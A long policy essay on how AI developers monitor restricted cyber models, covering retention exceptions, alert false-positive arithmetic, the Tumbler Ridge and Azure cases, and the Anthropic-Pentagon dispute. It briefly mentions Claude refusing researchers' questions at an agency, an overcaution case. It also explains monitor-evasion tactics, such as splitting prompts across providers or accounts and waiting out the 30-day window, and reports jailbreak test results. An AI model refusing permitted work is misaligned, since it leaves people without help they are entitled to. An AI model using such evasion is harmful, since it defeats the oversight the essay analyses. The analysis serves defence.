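Two exceptions weaken OpenAI's promise of zero data retention (ZDR). Under the first, Private Retention, OpenAI can tell a customer that a model is no longer eligible for ZDR and then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Its staff don't review that text unless the law requires it. Under the second, Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Even under ZDR, OpenAI also keeps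 images for human review if they may show child sexual abuse.

Reserving human review for customers who give some cause for concern is reasonable, since it leaves most customers' text unread. However, OpenAI promises to give affected customers written notice in advance. Honest companies need that notice to protect their clients, but it could also allow a company that is misusing the model to stop before the reviewers start reading.

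In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep only the alert and leave the case evidence with the customer. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

### Access through cloud platforms

Many companies use a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google instead of buying it from the developer. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider processes the data, keeps any retained text in its own environment, and runs the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards software there. On other platforms, such as Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data.

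When a cloud provider holds the text, Anthropic can't easily compare it with activity on other services. Suppose an attacker divides 300 variations of a prompt equally between Anthropic's own service, Amazon and Google, and each service's monitor raises an alert after 150 similar attempts. Each monitor would receive only 100, so none would raise an alert, whereas a single monitor covering all three services would raise one halfway through. The cloud provider may also know who the customer is when the developer doesn't.

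The cloud provider has some evidence that the developer lacks. It might notice that the same customer is using rented servers to scan other companies' networks. Sharing alerts would show both the provider and the developer more of what a customer is doing, but it would also mean exchanging customer information.

Limited visibility matters more for a permissive model, because preventing misuse depends more on monitoring when the model refuses less. OpenAI therefore has good reason to limit its permissive models on platforms where it can't see the user or the purpose of the request, or to demand more logging there. Similarly, Anthropic already accepts some outside security products built on its less restricted models only if it can retain the data.

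### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

As with classifiers, most of a monitor's alerts are false when misuse is rare. Suppose a model handles a million sessions, 10 of which are malicious. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so a reviewer would find misuse in roughly one in 112 alerts.

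A second stage of review can examine the alerts with more context. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and dismisses 98 per cent of the false ones.

| | Malicious sessions | Honest sessions | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the monitor | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | About 8 | About 20 | About 29% |

If a person needs 15 minutes to investigate an alert, 1,009 alerts take about 252 hours, or more than six working weeks. The 28 that remain after the second stage take about seven hours. But the second stage also means the developer misses about two malicious sessions instead of one.

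The second stage helps this much only if it uses evidence that the first lacked. Another classifier that reads the same text will tend to make the same mistakes. The customer's security team can get better evidence by asking the employee what she was doing and checking whether a client approved the test, which is a good reason to send alerts to customers. This works less well in a three-person consultancy, where the alert may go to the person who caused it.

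Recording each account's flags over time can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the million sessions come from 10,000 accounts with 100 sessions each, and the monitor's mistakes fall at random. Only one or two honest accounts would be wrongly flagged three or more times, while an attacker who ran all 10 malicious sessions through one account would be flagged about nine times. If the developer investigated only after three flags, it would find the attacker and avoid nearly all the false alerts. But if he spread the sessions across 10 accounts, none would get more than one flag from his malicious sessions, and the developer would miss him unless it could link the accounts.

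A developer can count flags without keeping the flagged text, which supports OpenAI's claim that it can detect some patterns this way. But the developer needs the text to tell whether three flags concern the same target or three unrelated jobs.

A monitor's false alarms aren't spread randomly across users. An approved penetration tester might trigger three flags in a morning just by doing her job. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent across all users could be many times higher among those with reduced refusals, whom the developer most needs to watch. OpenAI gave little detail on how it would handle false positives when it previewed its system, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*. Neither company's announcement gives a false-alarm rate or the share of attacks that its monitor catches.

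### Objections to the monitoring

According to Anthropic, customers in regulated industries generally accepted the need for monitoring, but many couldn't let Anthropic store the text. Strict rules can govern who sees privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information. A bank's own reviewers, unlike Anthropic's, already have the training and clearance to read such material. If another company held the sensitive data, the bank would also have to notify its customers and change contracts. In Europe, storage by the provider is awkward to approve under the General Data Protection Regulation and the rules for health and financial records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

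Storing prompts also raises a security objection, which is especially strong for cyber defenders because their prompts may describe unfixed flaws in important software. Thirty days of such prompts from many companies would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic replies that it restricts and logs human access, deletes most of the text on schedule and doesn't train models on it. These measures protect mainly against curious or careless employees, and less against a thief who breaks into the store. When customers store the prompts themselves, no single theft exposes everyone's secrets, but some customers will protect their data less well than Anthropic would.

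The 30-day period is harder to defend than the principle of keeping data for some time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that this had to be 30 days. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed how long a window its software examines at once, so customers can't judge how far apart an attacker would have to space requests. Keeping the window secret is sensible, since attackers would use the same figure, but they already know that most of the text disappears after 30 days and can wait that long if they are patient.

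In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Its willingness to take that commercial risk makes it less likely that the security argument was only a pretext for collecting data. OpenAI had a commercial incentive to offer zero data retention, which could attract customers who disliked Anthropic's rule. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal interpreted OpenAI's preview as a bid for those customers.

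Events since then have supported only part of Anthropic's case. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still depends on keeping the text, but Anthropic doesn't hold it. Anthropic has also made exceptions that are hard to reconcile with the word "essential". In late November, it was still letting eligible Cyber Verification Program customers who already had ZDR keep it for Mythos 5.2 until the new safeguards were available to them. These customers have passed vetting, which lowers the risk, but they also face fewer cybersecurity blocks than the public. So for a time, some of the people with access to the most dangerous abilities had less monitoring than an ordinary Fable user.

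The newer systems also give customers work that the developers would otherwise do. Help Net Security warned security chiefs at regulated firms that they would now have to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has people who investigate suspicious behaviour by employees, but a small water company may have nobody who can tell a real attack from a false alarm. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Those customers got the control over their data that they had asked for, but smaller organisations may have needed somebody else to read the alerts.

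### What outsiders can check

Customers can confirm some of the privacy claims themselves. A bank can see where its text is stored, who holds the keys and which accounts have opened the files. Wells Fargo's security chief, who helped shape Anthropic's system, said the bank's logs stay in an environment the bank manages, under its own keys.

It is much harder to confirm that nobody at the developer can read the text. The model has to process readable text to answer a prompt, and the monitor has to decrypt stored text to examine it. A customer's access log shows that the monitoring software opened a file, but not what the software did with the contents. In August, The Next Web wrote that outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim until the white paper appeared. A white paper lets experts look for faults in the design, but it can't prove that OpenAI's servers run the system it describes.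 Gogia similarly said that the architecture was entirely feasible and that the difficulty was in verifying it.

One possible answer is confidential computing, in which a processor runs software in an isolated area of memory that even the machine's operator can't normally read. The processor can also produce a signed statement identifying the software, which is called remote attestation. A customer's system could check this statement and release its decryption key only to a version of the monitor that an independent expert had examined. The customer would then rely on the hardware maker and the expert, and less on OpenAI's word.

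In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, argues that such methods can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. He also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because each one changes the software that the expert examined. If a new attack appears on a Friday night, OpenAI will want to change the monitor at once, and customers will have to choose between accepting unexamined code and keeping a monitor that misses the attack.

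In November, OpenAI began a closed test of Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the model processes them. If it works, OpenAI will depend even more on automated monitoring, because its staff will have no text to read when the monitor makes a mistake.

Neither company's announcement cites an independent audit of its privacy claims or a test of how well its monitor detects attacks. A customer's security team could test detection on a small scale by running a harmless imitation of an attack over several sessions and accounts and checking whether an alert arrives. The team would need the developer's permission, because an attacker could use the same experiment to learn how to avoid the monitor.

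## Whether monitoring commits a developer to refuse some uses

A monitor that works will sometimes show a developer that an approved customer is using the model for something the developer forbids. There is a simple argument that a developer that monitors for safety has already accepted that it must sometimes refuse:

1. A developer monitors in order to find certain uses of its model.
2. Finding those uses makes people safer only if somebody then does something about them.
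3. What the developer can do is refuse, by blocking the request or ending the customer's access.
4. So a developer that monitors for safety must be ready to refuse some uses.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is weaker, because someone other than the developer might act, and their action might not be a refusal.

### Other reasons to monitor

A developer might keep records only as evidence. If a thief uses an approved tester's account to break into a clinic, the clinic can use the record of the model's answers to learn which flaws to fix, and the police can use it to build a case. The developer can hand over this record without having refused any request. But once it has read the record, it knows who the thief is, and if it serves him again the next day, it is knowingly helping him.

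Monitoring can also deter people who expect a consequence such as dismissal or prosecution, which employers and courts can impose without the developer's help. A developer could bluff, but users compare experiences, and the threat stops deterring them if nobody ever carries it out.

Researchers might want to watch an attacker for a few days before blocking him, to learn his method and find his other accounts. This delays a refusal but rarely replaces it, because they usually use what they learn to build a classifier that blocks the method for everyone.

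Sometimes a developer monitors because it has to report what it finds. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, for example, but a company can report a user without deciding whether to cut off their access. Under the newer monitoring systems, a bank's own security staff may receive the alert and discipline the employee, so the developer doesn't need to refuse the bank.

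The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. Monitoring for safety commits a developer to making sure that somebody responds, but it commits the developer itself to refusing only when the model's answers are the means of doing harm and nobody else can intervene in time. That covers most serious misuse in cybersecurity and biology, because a thief getting a working exploit from a model will keep getting help until the model or its developer stops providing it.

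### Being able to refuse, intending to and promising to

"Ready to refuse" can mean that a developer is technically able to refuse, that it plans to refuse in certain cases, or that it has told customers or the public that it will. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly close an account. If the model runs on the customer's private network, the developer may be unable to cut off access, even if it intends to.

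Monitoring for safety makes sense only if somebody has the power to act on good enough evidence and intends to do so. The developer doesn't have to promise to act. OpenAI, for example, remains free to do nothing about an alert from Private Safety Processing. Some discretion is sensible when most alerts are false, but without a promise, a developer can easily abandon its intention to act when the customer is large. If a monitor flags the same behaviour at a bank that pays $50 million a year and at a one-person consultancy, a published rule makes it harder to excuse the bank and remove the consultancy.

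A developer can instead promise to permit every lawful use. It could still look for crimes and act on them. But it would have given up the right to stop lawful uses that it considered dangerous, so monitoring for them would achieve very little. The US Defense Department demanded such a promise from Anthropic in 2026.

### What approved users still may not do

OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy applies to everyone in Daybreak, including customers in the Red tier. It forbids using OpenAI's services to help compromise the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system", which roughly means tampering with its data, reading what should be private, or stopping it from working. When OpenAI began its trusted access pilot in February, its examples of prohibited behaviour included copying data out of systems, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. OpenAI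 also keeps some safeguards on for Red users.

Whether a use breaks these rules depends mostly on the circumstances, not the kind of text involved. For example, the cookie-decrypting program from OpenAI's August test is acceptable on a consenting client's laptops but is malware on a stranger's. A monitor can recognise some requests that hardly any contract would allow, such as a plan to wipe a working hospital's servers. For most other requests, the only evidence of permission available to the monitor is the user's claim to have it.

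To enforce the policy, OpenAI often needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the tester's contract or a complaint from the system's owner. It may have to ask the tester for proof before it can tell whether she has broken a rule, so it needs responses milder than expulsion.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What it can stop | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Careless breaches | Annoyance |
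| Answer from a weaker model | Help with that request | A worse answer |
| Suspension | All use of the account during an investigation | Days of lost work |
| Revocation | All later use of the account | Loss of the tool, and perhaps of clients |
| Report to the police | Harm that doesn't depend on the model | A police visit and lasting suspicion |

Milder responses also have drawbacks. A dishonest user who gets a warning learns that somebody has noticed, so he can change his method. If a weaker model answers instead, as with Fable's fallback, he can try again with different wording.

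A simple rule for deciding whether to respond to a user compares the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the user is malicious, H the harm that a response would prevent if she is, and C the harm it would do if she is honest. Responding is better than doing nothing when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + H).

If suspending a malicious user prevents 50 units of harm and suspending an honest one causes 1 unit of harm, suspension is worthwhile when the probability that the user is malicious exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. In the earlier illustration of a monitor's errors, 0.9 per cent of the first alerts were true, but 29 per cent of those that survived a second review were. On these figures, the developer should suspend accounts only after the second review.

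Now suppose that a report to the police does 100 units of harm to an honest user. If it prevents the same 50 units of harm, the developer should be at least 67 per cent sure before making it. But if the report might prevent a killing, counted as 10,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. Under this rule, the developer should report people who are almost certainly harmless, because the rare exception could do so much harm. The calculation leaves out the time police would spend on false reports and the chance that they would miss the true one among so many.

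### The account that OpenAI closed but did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after systems that scan for misuse, including the possible furthering of violence, detected it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Staff considered referring the account to law enforcement but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). OpenAI's threshold for referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Seek Your Sounds, and the company judged that the activity did not meet it.

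On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old account holder killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before killing herself, DW reports.

OpenAI had looked for a forbidden use, found one and banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, as a developer should if monitoring commits it to refusing some uses. But she had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Even a complete ban might not have saved anyone. An attacker who needs a model to write his exploit is hindered when the developer cuts him off, but somebody who already has guns may not be. Her messages mattered most as evidence about her, and closing the account did not give that evidence to anyone who could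 act on it.

OpenAI defended its high threshold by saying that over-enforcement can be distressing, for instance when police turn up at somebody's door. This concern is serious because many people write about violence they will never commit, and a troubled teenager may stop confiding in anyone if she thinks the police are reading. But requiring a risk to be both imminent and credible means requiring a lot of certainty, and the comparison of mistakes suggests that much less should be enough when the possible harm is a massacre. The police may also have information that OpenAI lacks, such as whether the person has weapons or a history of threats, so OpenAI could have reported doubtful cases without deciding them itself.

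The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says that OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged beforehand, and did not mention the account. By 26 February, OpenAI was saying that under its changed rules it would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). Rules written after a disaster will usually catch that disaster, so a harder test is how many harmless people OpenAI would also report under the new ones.

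Sam Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in the week before The New York Times (2026) reported on them on 4 September. The plaintiffs contend that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account.

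These lawsuits could discourage monitoring. OpenAI is open to this particular claim because its systems detected something, and a developer that had never monitored its users would have had nothing to report. If courts penalised only companies that detect something and don't report it, the easiest defence would be to monitor less. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a reasonable level of monitoring as well as reporting.

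Reporting an approved user of a restricted model would be easier in one respect, because the developer has usually checked her identity or knows her employer. It can therefore tell the police who to look for, and it has a better chance of recognising her if she applies again.

### Microsoft and a ban it could not monitor

The converse question is whether a ban on some use has any effect if the developer doesn't monitor for that use. Microsoft faced a version of this question with its cloud service, Azure. Its terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but it also promises not to read customers' content when it investigates such use.

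On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls that it had obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. According to the digital rights group EFF, the investigation, carried out with +972 Magazine and Local Call, concerned Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit.

Microsoft announced a review nine days later. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages without opening any of the ministry's content. These records contained evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions but continued its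 cybersecurity work for Israel.

A customer's bill might show that it stores a huge volume of audio and pays for software to transcribe it, but not whether the voices belong to a few hundred suspects or to most of a population. Microsoft's rule depended on that difference. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from getting. The ban gave Microsoft grounds to act, but the company learned where to look only through a leak and a newspaper's reporting. An AI developer that keeps no prompts would similarly have records of payments and volumes but little idea of what the customer had asked for.

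The refusal probably did little to stop the surveillance. Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's report. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that report, and it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to intelligence sources in the Guardian text that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

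Besides preventing harm, a company may refuse a use because it wants to stop taking part in something it thinks is wrong, which it can do even if a competitor steps in. The two reasons require different evidence. Microsoft could point to the disabled subscriptions to show that it had ended its own role, but it would have to know where the recordings went to claim that it had protected anyone's privacy.

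### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has used special models called Claude Gov. The department was a privileged user, with fewer restrictions than Anthropic's commercial terms impose. Its terms permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

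Anthropic had no way to monitor or enforce either limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls them "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the scoring system could not block anything.

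The Pentagon nevertheless fought to remove the restrictions. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

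The fight suggests that a ban still has some effect without monitoring. Government lawyers generally expect their colleagues to keep to a signed contract, contractors may see what the developer can't, and a breach might reach the newspapers. Hegseth also objected in principle to a supplier having any "veto power" over the military, so the fight was partly about who sets the limits rather than any operation the clause would have stopped.

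One episode shows how closely customers associate monitoring with refusal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use.

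#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
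| Why the government acted | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic, with a permanent injunction | For the government, by two votes to one |

The California court stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its speech. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after Hegseth formally found the company a security risk, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

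The D.C. Circuit considered a broader definition of risk, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. It accepted that Anthropic had no hidden switch, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the department can't use old versions forever. On this view, a developer that can't monitor or interrupt a customer can still refuse that customer later by training the next model to decline its requests. The court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

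The point about training is correct, and it fits what OpenAI's permissive models show about trained refusal. But every developer trains its models, so training doesn't explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than its competitors. The refusals are also weak evidence. A 2025 incident involved a commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court counted such refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them.

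Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until a court or the department changes it.

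#### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic, unlike other model-makers, had refused the "all lawful use" standard, which implies that OpenAI accepted it. The deal allegedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His description isn't neutral, since OpenAI is a rival and Anthropic had lost the Pentagon as a customer that day.

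The two terms can conflict. If the safety layer blocks only unlawful requests, OpenAI keeps its promise, but the law and the government's reading of it set all the limits. If the layer also blocks some lawful requests, OpenAI is refusing uses it agreed to allow. If the layer only alerts OpenAI and blocks nothing, the original problem would return, because OpenAI might learn of a lawful use it found abhorrent and have no right under the contract to stop it.

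### Whether a company may refuse a state

The best argument for a company's right to refuse starts from what it knows about its product. Based on Anthropic's training and testing, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If an aircraft maker warns that its plane can't fly safely in ice, the plane is still unsafe even if a general has the legal authority to order the flight.

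Legality is also an incomplete standard for a new technology. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency could lawfully buy location records, public posts and shopping data, then use a model to assemble a profile of every adult in a city. Lawmakers did not anticipate this because no staff could have done it by hand. The agency would often do this in secret, and its own lawyers would decide whether it was lawful.

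A refusal stated openly in advance also leaves the government free to use another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that under the majority's reading Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, a government could gradually remove every supplier's limits by punishing the first one to insist on them.

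The opposing argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company can criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Soldiers who depend on a model could die if it refused a request during a battle, when they would have no time to find another supplier.

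That argument grows stronger as the number of suppliers shrinks. If only three companies make models good enough for some task and all three refuse it, they have in effect set national policy. Someone would also have to interpret their terms, for example by deciding whether searching 10,000 Americans' messages for one terrorist is mass surveillance. A company that reserves the right to refuse is claiming that decision for itself. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a company with different politics refused to help enforce environmental law.

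The timing of a refusal matters a great deal, because the government can plan around limits that a supplier states before signing but not around losing a model during an operation. Most of the case against Anthropic concerned this kind of cutoff, which the company had no technical means of carrying out once it had delivered a model. On the facts the California court found, Anthropic was declining to sell its model for certain uses, and the reasonable response was to buy from another supplier. The government could also reasonably keep Claude out of its contractors' work on military systems, since it would otherwise be indirectly subject to the same limits. Hegseth's attempt to bar those contractors from all business with Anthropic went well beyond that.

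The scarcity problem remains, and a legislature is better placed to solve it than a defence secretary. Congress could decide which military uses of AI are lawful and when a supplier must provide AI for them, after a public debate in which developers could explain what their models do badly.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers and monitors the traffic can cut off a military customer at any moment, so a government that fears interruption has good reason to demand a copy on its own network. This gives the government reliable access, but the developer can no longer see how the model is used or stop it. A developer that agrees to this has to refuse the uses it objects to before it delivers the model, because afterwards it may learn about them only from news reports.

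## Measuring whether the restriction works and when to widen it

Withholding an ability makes some honest people's work harder, so a developer needs evidence that the restriction prevents enough harm to justify this. Four measurements would provide most of that evidence.

| Measure | What it counts | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Restricted help that people without approval get through the public model | Test results, but no rate for real use |
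| Approved misuse | Harm done through approved accounts | Individual incidents, but no rate |
| Time gained | How long defenders have an ability before attackers can get it without safeguards | Several estimates |
| Refused work | Legitimate requests that safeguards block or weaken | How often safeguards intervene, but not how often they are wrong |

A developer needs all four because it can improve one by worsening another, for instance by blocking so much that defenders can't use the model.

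### Restricted help through the public model

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had outsiders search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI tested Astra by counting how many prohibited requests it refused. The table gives the main results both companies reported.

| Who ran the test | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty | Over 1,000 hours of testing Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak |
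| Red-teaming organisations working with Anthropic | A search for universal jailbreaks that work on long agent tasks | None by the launch |
| The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | A brief first round of testing on Fable 5 | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| A partner that Anthropic did not name | Single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none |
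| OpenAI | Its own set of jailbreak attempts seeking prohibited cybersecurity help | Astra refused 91.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% |

The bug bounty result is encouraging, but a determined group could put in 1,000 hours quite quickly. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every 333 hours, they would have a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. Eight criminals working full time would put in 333 hours in just over a week. Skill probably matters more than hours, since AISI made progress in a short time.

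The partner's test was easier for Fable 5 to pass than Anthropic's own, because each request was a single message and the techniques were already public. Anthropic's automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task, and it could restart or rewind whenever Fable blocked it. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Fable resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed against the live system on more complex and realistic tasks.

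Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of OpenAI's prohibited requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41 per cent. The figure appears to cover only the model's trained refusals, so classifiers might block some of the requests it didn't refuse. But OpenAI chose the requests, and a real attacker can keep inventing new ones. OpenAI also replays jailbreaks from earlier testing, which confirms that those jailbreaks still fail but can't reveal new ones.

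Anthropic's testers were looking for one method that works on almost everything, while OpenAI counted individual refusals, so these results don't show which company's safeguards are better. The results also don't measure how much a successful request would help an attacker. The bypass that Amazon reported in Fable 5, for example, gave attackers almost nothing that weaker public models didn't already offer.

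A useful measure of leakage would therefore compare what an attacker gets from the public model with what he could get elsewhere. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is plausible, since anyone who downloads a model can alter it. For any task that both GLM-5.3 and Fable can do, an attacker has little reason to spend weeks trying to get past Fable's classifiers.

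### Harm by approved users

Vetting lets in some malicious applicants, and thieves can take over honest users' accounts. Neither Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 nor OpenAI's of Astra gives a figure for the harm done through approved access. In the best-known case of unauthorised use, the forum group that got into Mythos Preview apparently did not use it for hacking, but one harmless case is not enough to estimate the rate of harm.

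A developer could publish the number of approved accounts it has closed for misuse, but this would include only the misuse it detected. To estimate the rest, it could pay testers to pass vetting and then imitate attacks on systems set up for the purpose. If its monitors caught 60 per cent of the imitations and it had confirmed six real cases, it would estimate about ten cases in total. This estimate might be too low, because real attackers have more reason to hide than testers do.

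Such a rate would mean little for a programme with 50 members, but OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA. With that many users, a developer could also compare tiers to learn whether Red's stricter checks prevent more misuse than Blue's.

### What defenders found and what they fixed

Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That total counts discoveries, but users are safer only after a maintainer has confirmed a flaw and written a fix, and the users have installed it.

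Even a careful search can miss many vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reported that Mythos found 271 in Firefox in the spring. Several generations of models had searched the browser by November, but OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81 that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also identified 30 known Firefox issues as more serious than earlier reports had suggested, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

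The numbers were larger in OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system. International Business Times reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Leon reports in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber to Find Vulnerabilities Before Hackers Do* that the whole campaign cost about $1.2 million in computing, or roughly $1,280 per exploit.

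Less information is available about repairs, and some of it conflicts. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla has released fixes for "many" of the 81 Firefox flaws. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches, and that work on other fixes was still in progress. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports however that the owners had patched everything. The more cautious accounts are more likely to be right, because a candidate patch is only a proposal until a maintainer has reviewed it. International Business Times notes that few outsiders have verified the results.

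Finding flaws faster can overwhelm the people who have to fix them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that many maintainers already had more reports to sort through but no more time to do it. In OpenAI's programme with the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers review the findings and help write the patches. A developer that wants to know whether selective access benefits the public should therefore publish how many flaws were found, how many fixes maintainers have released and how quickly they released them.

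The Firefox and Linux results are also weak evidence for letting customers use a restricted model, because OpenAI's own researchers did the work. These results suggest that a developer could protect a lot of shared software without giving anyone else access. Glasswing's total is better evidence for outside access, since the partners could examine private code and systems that Anthropic would never see.

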